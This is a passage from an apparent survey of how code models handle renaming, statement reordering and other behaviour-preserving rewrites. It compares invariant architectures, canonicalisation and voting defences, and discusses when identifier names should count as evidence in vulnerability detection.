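Pei and colleagues trained SymC from scratch to predict the names of Java methods, then reordered independent statements in the test methods. The comparison models date from 2023 or earlier.

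| Model (parameters) | F1 before reordering | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| SymC (68 million) | 36.3 | 0% |
| WizardCoder (3 billion) | 33.9 | 14% |
| CodeLlama (7 billion) | 31.7 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 30.3 | 43% |
| Graph neural network (53 million) | 1.6 | 7% |

The graph network's 7% is misleading, because its low F1 shows that it almost never predicted the right name. SymC did change 0.1% of its predictions in one of four tests. The researchers attribute this to rounding, since the model stored its numbers in only 16 bits.

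The distance matrix itself seems to help. In a task on machine code, SymC scored 14.5% higher than the same network with all distances set equal, which ignores order, and 36.4% higher than one with ordinary relative positions.

SymC's guarantee covers only reordering. When an attack altered programs through renaming, dead code, loop unrolling and similar rewrites, SymC changed 26% of its predictions, compared with 47% to 51% for three pretrained code models. The theory behind SymC also requires every rewrite to be reversible by another rewrite in the set. Permutations meet this condition, but inserting dead code would require a different formalism.

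SymC misses even some harmless reorderings, because its analysis conservatively treats any two statements that access memory as dependent. A model that generates code could not use the method unchanged, because causal attention depends on the order of the text.

*Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) also uses reordering, training a model to rewrite a program with its independent statements in a different order. This teaches the model about dependences but does not guarantee invariance.

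### Transformers that ignore the choice of names

Renaming needs a different change to the architecture. *Renamer* (Ankner, Renda and Carbin, 2023) describes a code transformer that is invariant to variable renaming. On a task that simulates a processor, its error was between 24.79% and 52.8% lower than an ordinary transformer's.

Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, achieve the same invariance by running one copy of the computation, called a stream, for each name. In the stream for a given name, one vector stands for that name and a single shared vector stands for all other names. Their experiments use logical formulas, but the idea is easy to show on a line of `sum`:

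```
program text        total += a[i];
stream for total    THIS  += OTHER[OTHER];
stream for i        OTHER += OTHER[THIS];
stream for a        OTHER += THIS[OTHER];
stream for n        OTHER += OTHER[OTHER];
```

Renaming `total` to `acc` leaves the variable's stream unchanged because the streams contain no names, so the rename cannot affect the model.

A single stream loses information. In the stream for `total`, the conditions `i <= n` and `n <= i` both become `OTHER <= OTHER`. The model therefore averages the streams into a combined view, but wherever a name occurs, it uses the vector from that name's own stream. Each stream can then attend to the combined view. Removing this step reduced accuracy on one task from 95.1% to 72.4%.

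For the output, the model averages the streams' scores for ordinary tokens and takes the score for each name from that name's stream. If f is a renaming and M is the model, the result is

M(f(x)) = f(M(x)).

This is equivariance. Renaming only changes the order of the streams. All streams share the same weights, so each computes the same thing as before, and their average doesn't depend on their order.

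An earlier paper, *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (2024), instead gave each name a partly random vector. According to Işık and Li, this makes a model more robust to renaming, but two runs with different random numbers can still give different outputs.

In one of their experiments, the models had to find truth values that make a formula true. An ordinary transformer solved 95.6% of the test formulas. When the researchers renamed the variables in the training data so that they always first appeared in the same order, the ordinary transformer's accuracy fell to 41.6%. The new model, trained on the same data, reached 98.0%.

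They also measured consistency by renaming each formula in every possible way, undoing the renaming in the answers and counting how many different answers remained. With five variables, the new model scored 100%, the ordinary transformer 76% and GPT-5.2 only 1%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 99.7% of the formulas. Most formulas have several solutions, so a model can answer nearly every version differently and still be right. But whether a function has a flaw has only one correct answer, so a model that changes its verdict between equivalent versions must be wrong on some of them.

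The method gets slower as the number of names grows, because attention over S streams takes S times as much computation. With ten streams, though, the measured time per formula rose only from 3.38 to 5.13 milliseconds. Işık and Li think the method requires too much computation for programs with hundreds of local variables. It also can't produce a name that is absent from the input, so it suits judging code better than writing it.

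Another limit is that the theorem covers only renamings that replace one name with another everywhere. Suppose a function uses `i` in two separate loops and a programmer renames only the second one to `j`. The program behaves the same, but the number of names rises, so the streams differ. Covering this case requires a stream for each variable, not each name, and a tool that works out which variable each use of a name refers to.

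### Rewriting every program into one form first

Canonicalisation changes the model's input rather than the model. A program N converts all code into a standard form, and the model reads only that form. If N gives the same output for x and T(x), any model that reads only N(x) is exactly invariant to T.

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, describe the ideal normalizer N using a graph of all possible programs, with an edge wherever one allowed rewrite turns one program into another. All programs that are connected, directly or through others, must get the same answer, so N can replace every program in a connected group with the same member, chosen arbitrarily.

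The simplest practical step is to number the variables in order of appearance. In the function `sum`, `a`, `n`, `total` and `i` become `v0` to `v3`, and the renamed version of the function produces the same text. Logicians similarly use de Bruijn indices, which replace each variable with a number that identifies where it is bound. As *A simple formalization of alpha-equivalence* (2025) explains, two terms that differ only in the names of their bound variables then become identical.

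Numbering doesn't remove the swap of the declarations, and it even spreads the difference:

```c
/* from the original */
int v2 = 0;  int v3 = 0;
while (v3 <= v1) { v2 += v0[v3]; v3++; }
return v2;

/* from the version with swapped declarations */
int v2 = 0;  int v3 = 0;
while (v2 <= v1) { v3 += v0[v2]; v2++; }
return v3;
```

The swap originally changed two lines, and now it changes four others. To remove both rewrites, N has to handle them together. It can generate every order that the dependence graph allows, number the variables in each, and keep the text that comes first alphabetically. `sum` has two such orders, and N turns both into the second text above. A function with ten independent declarations has 3,628,800 orders, so this exact method soon becomes slow.

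Wang and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that rewrites a program with simplifying rules until none applies. The rules turn every `for` loop into a `while` loop, split compound conditions and delete unused variables. The process must end, because each rule lowers a count such as the number of `for` loops. But two equivalent programs may end up in different forms, so the shortcut does not strictly guarantee invariance. One rule also replaces `int` with a wider type, which preserves behaviour only approximately.

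They tested the shortcut on models that identify a program's author, using an attack that rewrites code to mislead the models. Accuracy on attacked programs was more than 70% higher than without a defence and more than 45% higher than with adversarial training. Training took less than 12 hours instead of more than 20 days. The rules covered 35 of the attack's 42 kinds of edit, but they did not cover renaming, or moving a function's body into its caller.

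| Step | Rewrites it removes | Rewrites of `sum` that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete comments and reformat | spacing, line breaks, comments | all others |
| Number the variables | renaming local variables | swap, loop form, helper |
| Apply rules such as `for` to `while` | those with a rule | those without one |
| Compile and optimise | usually names, loop form, dead code, small helpers | unrolling, sometimes the swap |

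Training and testing code need to be reformatted with the same script, because PDBERT did worse when Li and colleagues removed the line breaks that its training data had kept. Deleting line breaks can also break code, since any code that follows a `//` comment then becomes part of the comment.

Compiling removes the most differences, but it can also remove the flaw a detector is meant to find. Suppose a program calls `sum` and ignores the result. If the compiler can see the function's body, it may delete the whole call, including the read past the end of the array. The read is undefined behaviour, so the compiler doesn't have to keep it.

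A detector given only the optimised code could then rightly report that this build is safe, even though another compiler or setting would leave the out-of-bounds read in place. Unoptimised intermediate code keeps the flaw but also keeps many harmless differences. A tool could instead insert explicit bounds checks before optimising. A failed check would stop the program with an error, which is defined behaviour, so the optimiser would have to preserve it.

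### Voting over several versions

Invariance can also be achieved without changing the model, by averaging its outputs over a complete list of equivalent versions of the program. Suppose a detector gives `sum` a score of 0.7 with its declarations in the original order and 0.4 with them swapped. The average is 0.55 whichever version the user submits, because both lead to the same list.

The names in a program can be changed in far too many ways to list them all, so the tool has to sample the changes at random. In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) make 100 copies of each program. In each copy, they insert, replace or delete some characters in a randomly chosen 90% of the names. The model makes a prediction for each copy, and the majority prediction becomes the final output.

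The guarantee rests on a counting argument. Suppose a program has h names, each copy keeps k of them and replaces the rest with random strings, and an attacker has renamed r of them. If a copy keeps none of the names that the attacker changed, it tells the model nothing about the attack. The probability that a copy keeps at least one of them is

β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k names from h. If the model answers "vulnerable" on a share p of all possible copies, the attack can lower that share by at most β. The majority is therefore safe if p − β is above one half.

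`sum` has four local names. Suppose each copy keeps one of them and p is 0.95. If the attacker changes one name, β is 1/4 and the model still labels at least 70% of the copies "vulnerable". If the attacker changes two, as in our standard rename of `total` and `i`, β is 1/2 and the guarantee no longer holds. Replacing all four names in every copy would make β zero and cover any renaming, but the model's input would then contain no real local names.

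For defect detection, Han and colleagues report an average guaranteed limit of 1.63 changed names, in functions that average 6.55 names. This limit is too high for two reasons. Their proof assumes that a picked name disappears completely, but their edits leave part of it, as when `env` becomes `enQv`. They also subtract β·p instead of the safe bound, β, which treats the model's answer as independent of which names a copy keeps.

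The practical gains don't depend on the proof. With CodeBERT as the detector, the attack success rate fell from 42.4% to 9.7%, while accuracy stayed at about 62%. Using 1,000 copies was no better than using 100. Each function took 0.724 seconds, compared with 0.010 to 0.016 seconds for models given extra training and run once per function. With a large language model billed by the token, 100 copies would cost about 100 times as much as one.

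A sampled vote isn't strictly invariant either. If the model labels 55% of all possible copies "vulnerable", a random sample of 100 will have a majority for "safe" about 13% of the time.

Voting also does little to correct ordinary mistakes, since the vote is still wrong when the model is wrong about most versions of a program. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023) used voting to replace wrong predictions in defect detection and corrected 1.47% of them, compared with 20.92% for its own method.

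### Why no design can cover every rewrite

Each of these methods covers a limited set of rewrites. No useful method can cover every semantics-preserving rewrite because, by Rice's theorem, a computable representation that is invariant to all of them must be the same for every program.

Suppose a computable representation R were invariant to every equivalent rewrite but still distinguished the flawed `sum` from the repaired one. The two versions behave differently, because the flawed one adds three elements when it should add the first two elements of a longer array.

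Let L be a program that runs forever. R gives the two versions of `sum` different results, so at least one of them, call it A, must have a different result from L. Take any program p and any input j, and build a program t that first runs p on j and then does what A does. If p stops on j, t behaves like A and R(t) = R(A). If p never stops, t behaves like L and R(t) = R(L). Computing R(t) would therefore show whether p stops on j. No algorithm can do this for every p and j, so no such R exists.

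A designer who wants to distinguish inequivalent programs has to leave some equivalent programs with different representations. The designer can choose which ones, and can always improve that choice. Any canonicaliser that merges only equivalent programs fails to merge some equivalent pair. Adding a rule for that pair gives a better canonicaliser, which still misses another pair.

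## Should a code model ignore names and style?

A code model should ignore names and style when judging what a program does, because the answer depends only on the program's behaviour. It should not ignore them when judging whether the program does what its author intended, because names and comments are often the only record of that intention in the code.

### The case for ignoring names

A compiler translates `sum` into the same instructions whatever the programmer calls `total` and `i`, so a verdict about the out-of-bounds read shouldn't depend on those names. Most conventional tools already ignore names. *DeepBugs* (Pradel and Sen, 2018) points out that popular bug finders such as FindBugs mostly give the same results if someone replaces every name in a program with a meaningless one.

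*Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) tests 22 language models on the OWASP benchmark, a public set of programs with known flaws. Most of the models did worse after the names in the code were changed, although the flaws were still there.

A model can also carry wrong names into its own output. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 made deliberately obscured code readable again and kept plausible but wrong names. This matters most when the code's author may be hostile, since a malware writer can choose misleading names.

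Names can mislead a detector even when no one intends them to, because each project has its own vocabulary, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026), renaming slightly improved how well detectors trained on the video software FFmpeg ranked functions from another project, QEMU. But it also helped a detector that used only code metrics, not names, so misleading names can't be the whole explanation.

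### Names record what the author intended

Here is a complete Python function:

```python
def is_admin(user):
    return True
```

Suppose a program calls a function to decide who may delete accounts, and the function accepts everyone. Anyone can then delete accounts, even though the function never crashes or misuses memory. If we rename the function to `accept_everyone` throughout the program, the program behaves exactly as before, but the function now does what its name describes. A detector that is invariant to this renaming must give both versions the same label, so it is wrong about one of them.

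Renaming can also change behaviour in a language like Python, where, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues note, a program can look up a function by a name it assembles while running. A program that joins `is_` and `admin` to find the function `is_admin` would stop working if that function were renamed.

*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example. The line `return sorted(list)` is correct if the programmer wants capitalized words first, but a bug if case shouldn't matter. To measure how much it helps to have the intention recorded in comments, they trained two small models to repair Java methods. CodeT5+ exactly reproduced the developer's fix 3.26% of the time without comments and 9.80% when both the training and test methods had comments. DeepSeek-Coder's rate rose from 5.57% to 12.77%.

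These gains are probably larger than ordinary comments would give. GPT-3.5 wrote the comments from the repaired code, so some of them may describe the fix itself. Only about a fifth of the original methods had any comments.

Many real vulnerabilities resemble `is_admin`. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) examined 50 recent vulnerabilities and concluded that 21 fit no general pattern that a conventional tool could search for. In one, a function called `cancel` checks that a payment belongs to the right website but not that it belongs to the user cancelling it. This is a bug only if users are not supposed to cancel each other's payments.

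Their system, CREED, asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 what the developer seems to have assumed, whether the assumption is reasonable and when it would fail. It correctly explained 39 of the 50 flaws, including 15 of the 21. In 33 cases it reported the flaw in the vulnerable function and not in the patched one. Liu and Böhme didn't rename anything, so we don't know how much CREED relies on names like `cancel`. Names aren't always enough. Finding one flaw that CREED missed required knowing that a user who may not download a file shouldn't be able to share it.

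Names can help a model find even ordinary mistakes. Pradel and Sen trained a classifier on JavaScript code with deliberately introduced errors, such as swapped arguments. Because `i` is a common name for a loop counter, the classifier flagged `2%i==0` in a loop in new code where the programmer meant `i%2==0`. Of the 150 warnings they inspected, 102 pointed to real bugs or quality problems.

Language models don't always use such clues well. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, asked models whether the expected result in a software test was correct. GPT-4o-mini accepted correct results 60.3% of the time when the code was also correct, but only 46.6% of the time after the researchers had introduced a fault into the code. The model based its answers partly on what the faulty code did.

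Meaningful names reduced such mistakes. When the researchers replaced the names in developers' own tests with names like `test0` and `var0`, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains the practical risk, which is that a test with the wrong expectation passes on the faulty code.

### When the names belong to another program

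Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when names and code disagree. They call a disproportionate reliance on names "lexical overemphasis" or, as a metaphor, "lexical superstition". They renamed functions, parameters and local variables in three ways:

- similar names, which keep roughly the original meaning
- placeholders, such as `func0` and `var0`
- names from an unrelated program, matched by kind and order of appearance

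They renamed only what the code itself defined, and checked that the syntax tree stayed the same apart from the names. The models had to match functions with descriptions, find a function from its description, summarise functions and complete partly written ones. The first three tasks used 600 documented functions, and the last used HumanEval without its problem descriptions.

The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results, except for search, which used OpenAI's Text-embedding-3. The search score is 100 if the right function always ranks first, and a search that ranks it second counts half. The summary score measures how much the wording overlaps with a human-written summary.

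| Task | Original | Similar names | Placeholders | Another program's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (accuracy) | 88.3% | 84.7% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| Search (score) | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Summaries (score) | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Completion (passes tests) | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

Names from another program did the most harm for every model on every task. Placeholders were less harmful in completion, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved with them, from 86.2% to 89.4%.

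Descriptions are harder to match when useful information is missing, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that a model trusts names too much. Shen and colleagues therefore had the models choose between a description of the actual function and one of the program that had supplied the names. With placeholders, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Llama 3 chose correctly at least 98.6% of the time, about as often as with the original names. With the other program's names, they chose correctly only 73% to 79% of the time.

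The code therefore contained enough information for these three models to choose correctly, but the wrong names misled them. This is the study's best evidence of overreliance on names. In one completion example, GPT-3.5 received the start of a function that computes the average distance from the mean but was named `even_odd_count`. It wrote code that counts even and odd numbers.

When the researchers changed only one name at a time, replacing the function's name hurt summaries most, although it appeared only 1.1 times per function on average. Replacing parameter names had the next largest effect, followed by local variable names.

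A separate test of type inference limits the conclusion. The models had to name the type, such as list or string, of each of 317 Python variables whose type was clear from the surrounding code. Renaming only that variable, either to a placeholder or to a name that suggests another type, changed accuracy by about three points at most, and no change was statistically significant.

Shen and colleagues conclude that names matter less when nearby code determines the answer. That is plausible, but this test changed only one variable name instead of every eligible name, so the smaller change could explain part of the difference.

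The models' reliance on names was hard to remove. Warning them about unreliable names, or asking them to replace the names with placeholders first, closed only part of the gap. Training CodeT5 on code with placeholder names raised its summary score from 11.7 to 15.0 on code that used another program's names, but lowered it from 22.6 to 20.9 on the original code.

The researchers caution that their results come from the models' outputs and do not identify an internal mechanism. For example, GPT-3.5's summaries still scored 15.0, compared with 18.8 originally, after the researchers randomly shuffled all the tokens in each function. This shows that the model can get much of its summary score from words alone, but not that it processes code as an unordered collection of words. The researchers also do not recommend that models ignore names. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

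### When the names disappear

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat newer models on code with uninformative names, using contest solutions from LiveCodeBench and ClassEval, a set of Python classes written for practical purposes. GPT-4o graded the summaries. The output-prediction figures are for contest programs with placeholder names.

| Model | Summaries of classes | Summaries of contest code | Predicting outputs |
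|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 58.7 | 73.4 → 70.1 | 82.9% → 75.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 99.3% → 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 99.3% → 98.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 → 66.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 | 80.2% → 65.3% |

Names matter much more for the classes than for the contest code, whose variable names have a median length of two characters. In one example, GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from its original names but described the renamed version line by line. Some of this loss is reasonable, because a summary should explain what code is for, and the names were part of the evidence for that.

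That excuse doesn't apply when a model has to predict a program's output. Le and colleagues suspect that familiar names help models recall memorised answers. When they gave the contest programs new inputs, Llama 4 Maverick returned the output for the old input in nine cases with the original names and in three with misleading names.

Memory is probably not the whole explanation. Misleading names were no worse than placeholders in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. In six of the eight, the most harmful names were long strings that look almost alike. The models may have confused one variable with another, which is a failure to track names rather than a reliance on their meaning.

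### What each task needs

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers that test models by rewriting code. The standard test expects the same output before and after a rewrite. That expectation isn't always right, so the reviewers recommend defining how the two outputs should relate for each task.

| Task | What the answer should do after a rename | Example |
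|---|---|---|
| Clone detection, equivalence checking, predicting outputs, finding memory errors | Stay the same (invariance) | The renamed `sum` still reads out of bounds |
| Completing and repairing code | Use the new names (equivariance) | The repair becomes `while (k < n)` |
| Reviewing access control, writing tests | Change if the name expressed a purpose | `is_admin` becomes `accept_everyone` |
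| Identifying authors, reviewing names | Change if the names or style are the evidence | A method's name no longer fits its body |

Whether a model should ignore names can depend on the step of the task. *Deep Learning-Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (2025) describes tools that look for misleading method names by generating a name from the method's body and comparing it with the actual one. The generation step should ignore the current name, but the comparison step needs it. Such a tool would be unlikely to suggest `is_admin` for a method whose body is only `return True`.

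Different names in one program can also need different treatment. Işık and Li's theorem guarantees equivariance only for a chosen set of interchangeable names. A designer could put local variables in that set and keep function names as ordinary words. Renaming the variable `total` could then never change the model's verdict, but renaming the function `is_admin` could.

Models that write code also need to capture style. *NatGen* (2022) describes training a model to restore ordinary code from an unnatural but equivalent rewrite. The model has to represent both that the two versions do the same thing and that one is more natural. These goals can conflict in embeddings, as shown by the trade-off between finding code with the same function and finding code by the same author.

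### Names as evidence that code can overrule

A model could use names as evidence about behaviour and let the code overrule them. Let b be a possible behaviour of a function. If the name and the visible code are independent clues to that behaviour, Bayes' rule gives

P(b | name, code) ∝ P(b) · P(name | b) · P(code | b).

Suppose the body of `is_admin` is `return check(user)`, and we can't see `check`. Before looking at the name, we think the function is equally likely to accept only administrators or everyone. If programmers are 20 times as likely to use the name `is_admin` for the first kind of function as for the second, the probability that it accepts only administrators is 20/21, or about 95%. If we then see that `check` always returns true, we know the function accepts everyone, and the name no longer affects the answer.

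The models of Shen and colleagues came close to this ideal in type inference, but not when they chose between descriptions.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tried to build the distinction into a model. Their method, CREAM, trains one branch on the names, one on the rest of the code and one on both together. To make a prediction, it subtracts the direct influence of the names-only branch. With CodeBERT, this improved function naming by 37.9% on code with randomly exchanged names and by 0.5% on the original code. For defect detection, the gains were 8.3% and 0.9%. A wrong name can still affect the result because the combined branch receives the names.

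An experiment could test the middle position by combining every name with every body and asking two questions about each function:

| Name | Body | Does it accept an ordinary user? | Does it do what its name describes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `is_admin` | `return user.role == "admin"` | no | yes |
| `is_admin` | `return True` | yes | no |
| `accept_everyone` | `return user.role == "admin"` | no | no |
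| `accept_everyone` | `return True` | yes | yes |

The first answer depends only on the body, while the second depends on both the body and the names. A model that ignores names, or considers only names, therefore gets exactly half of the second column right. A model that uses names properly would get both columns right.

The experiment would need hundreds of such sets, so that a model couldn't succeed by recognising a few suspicious phrases. It should also include functions that call hidden code, where a good model would rely on the function's name until it is given that code. Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Shen and colleagues changed only the names, and in their `belowZero` example Nguyen and colleagues changed only the code.
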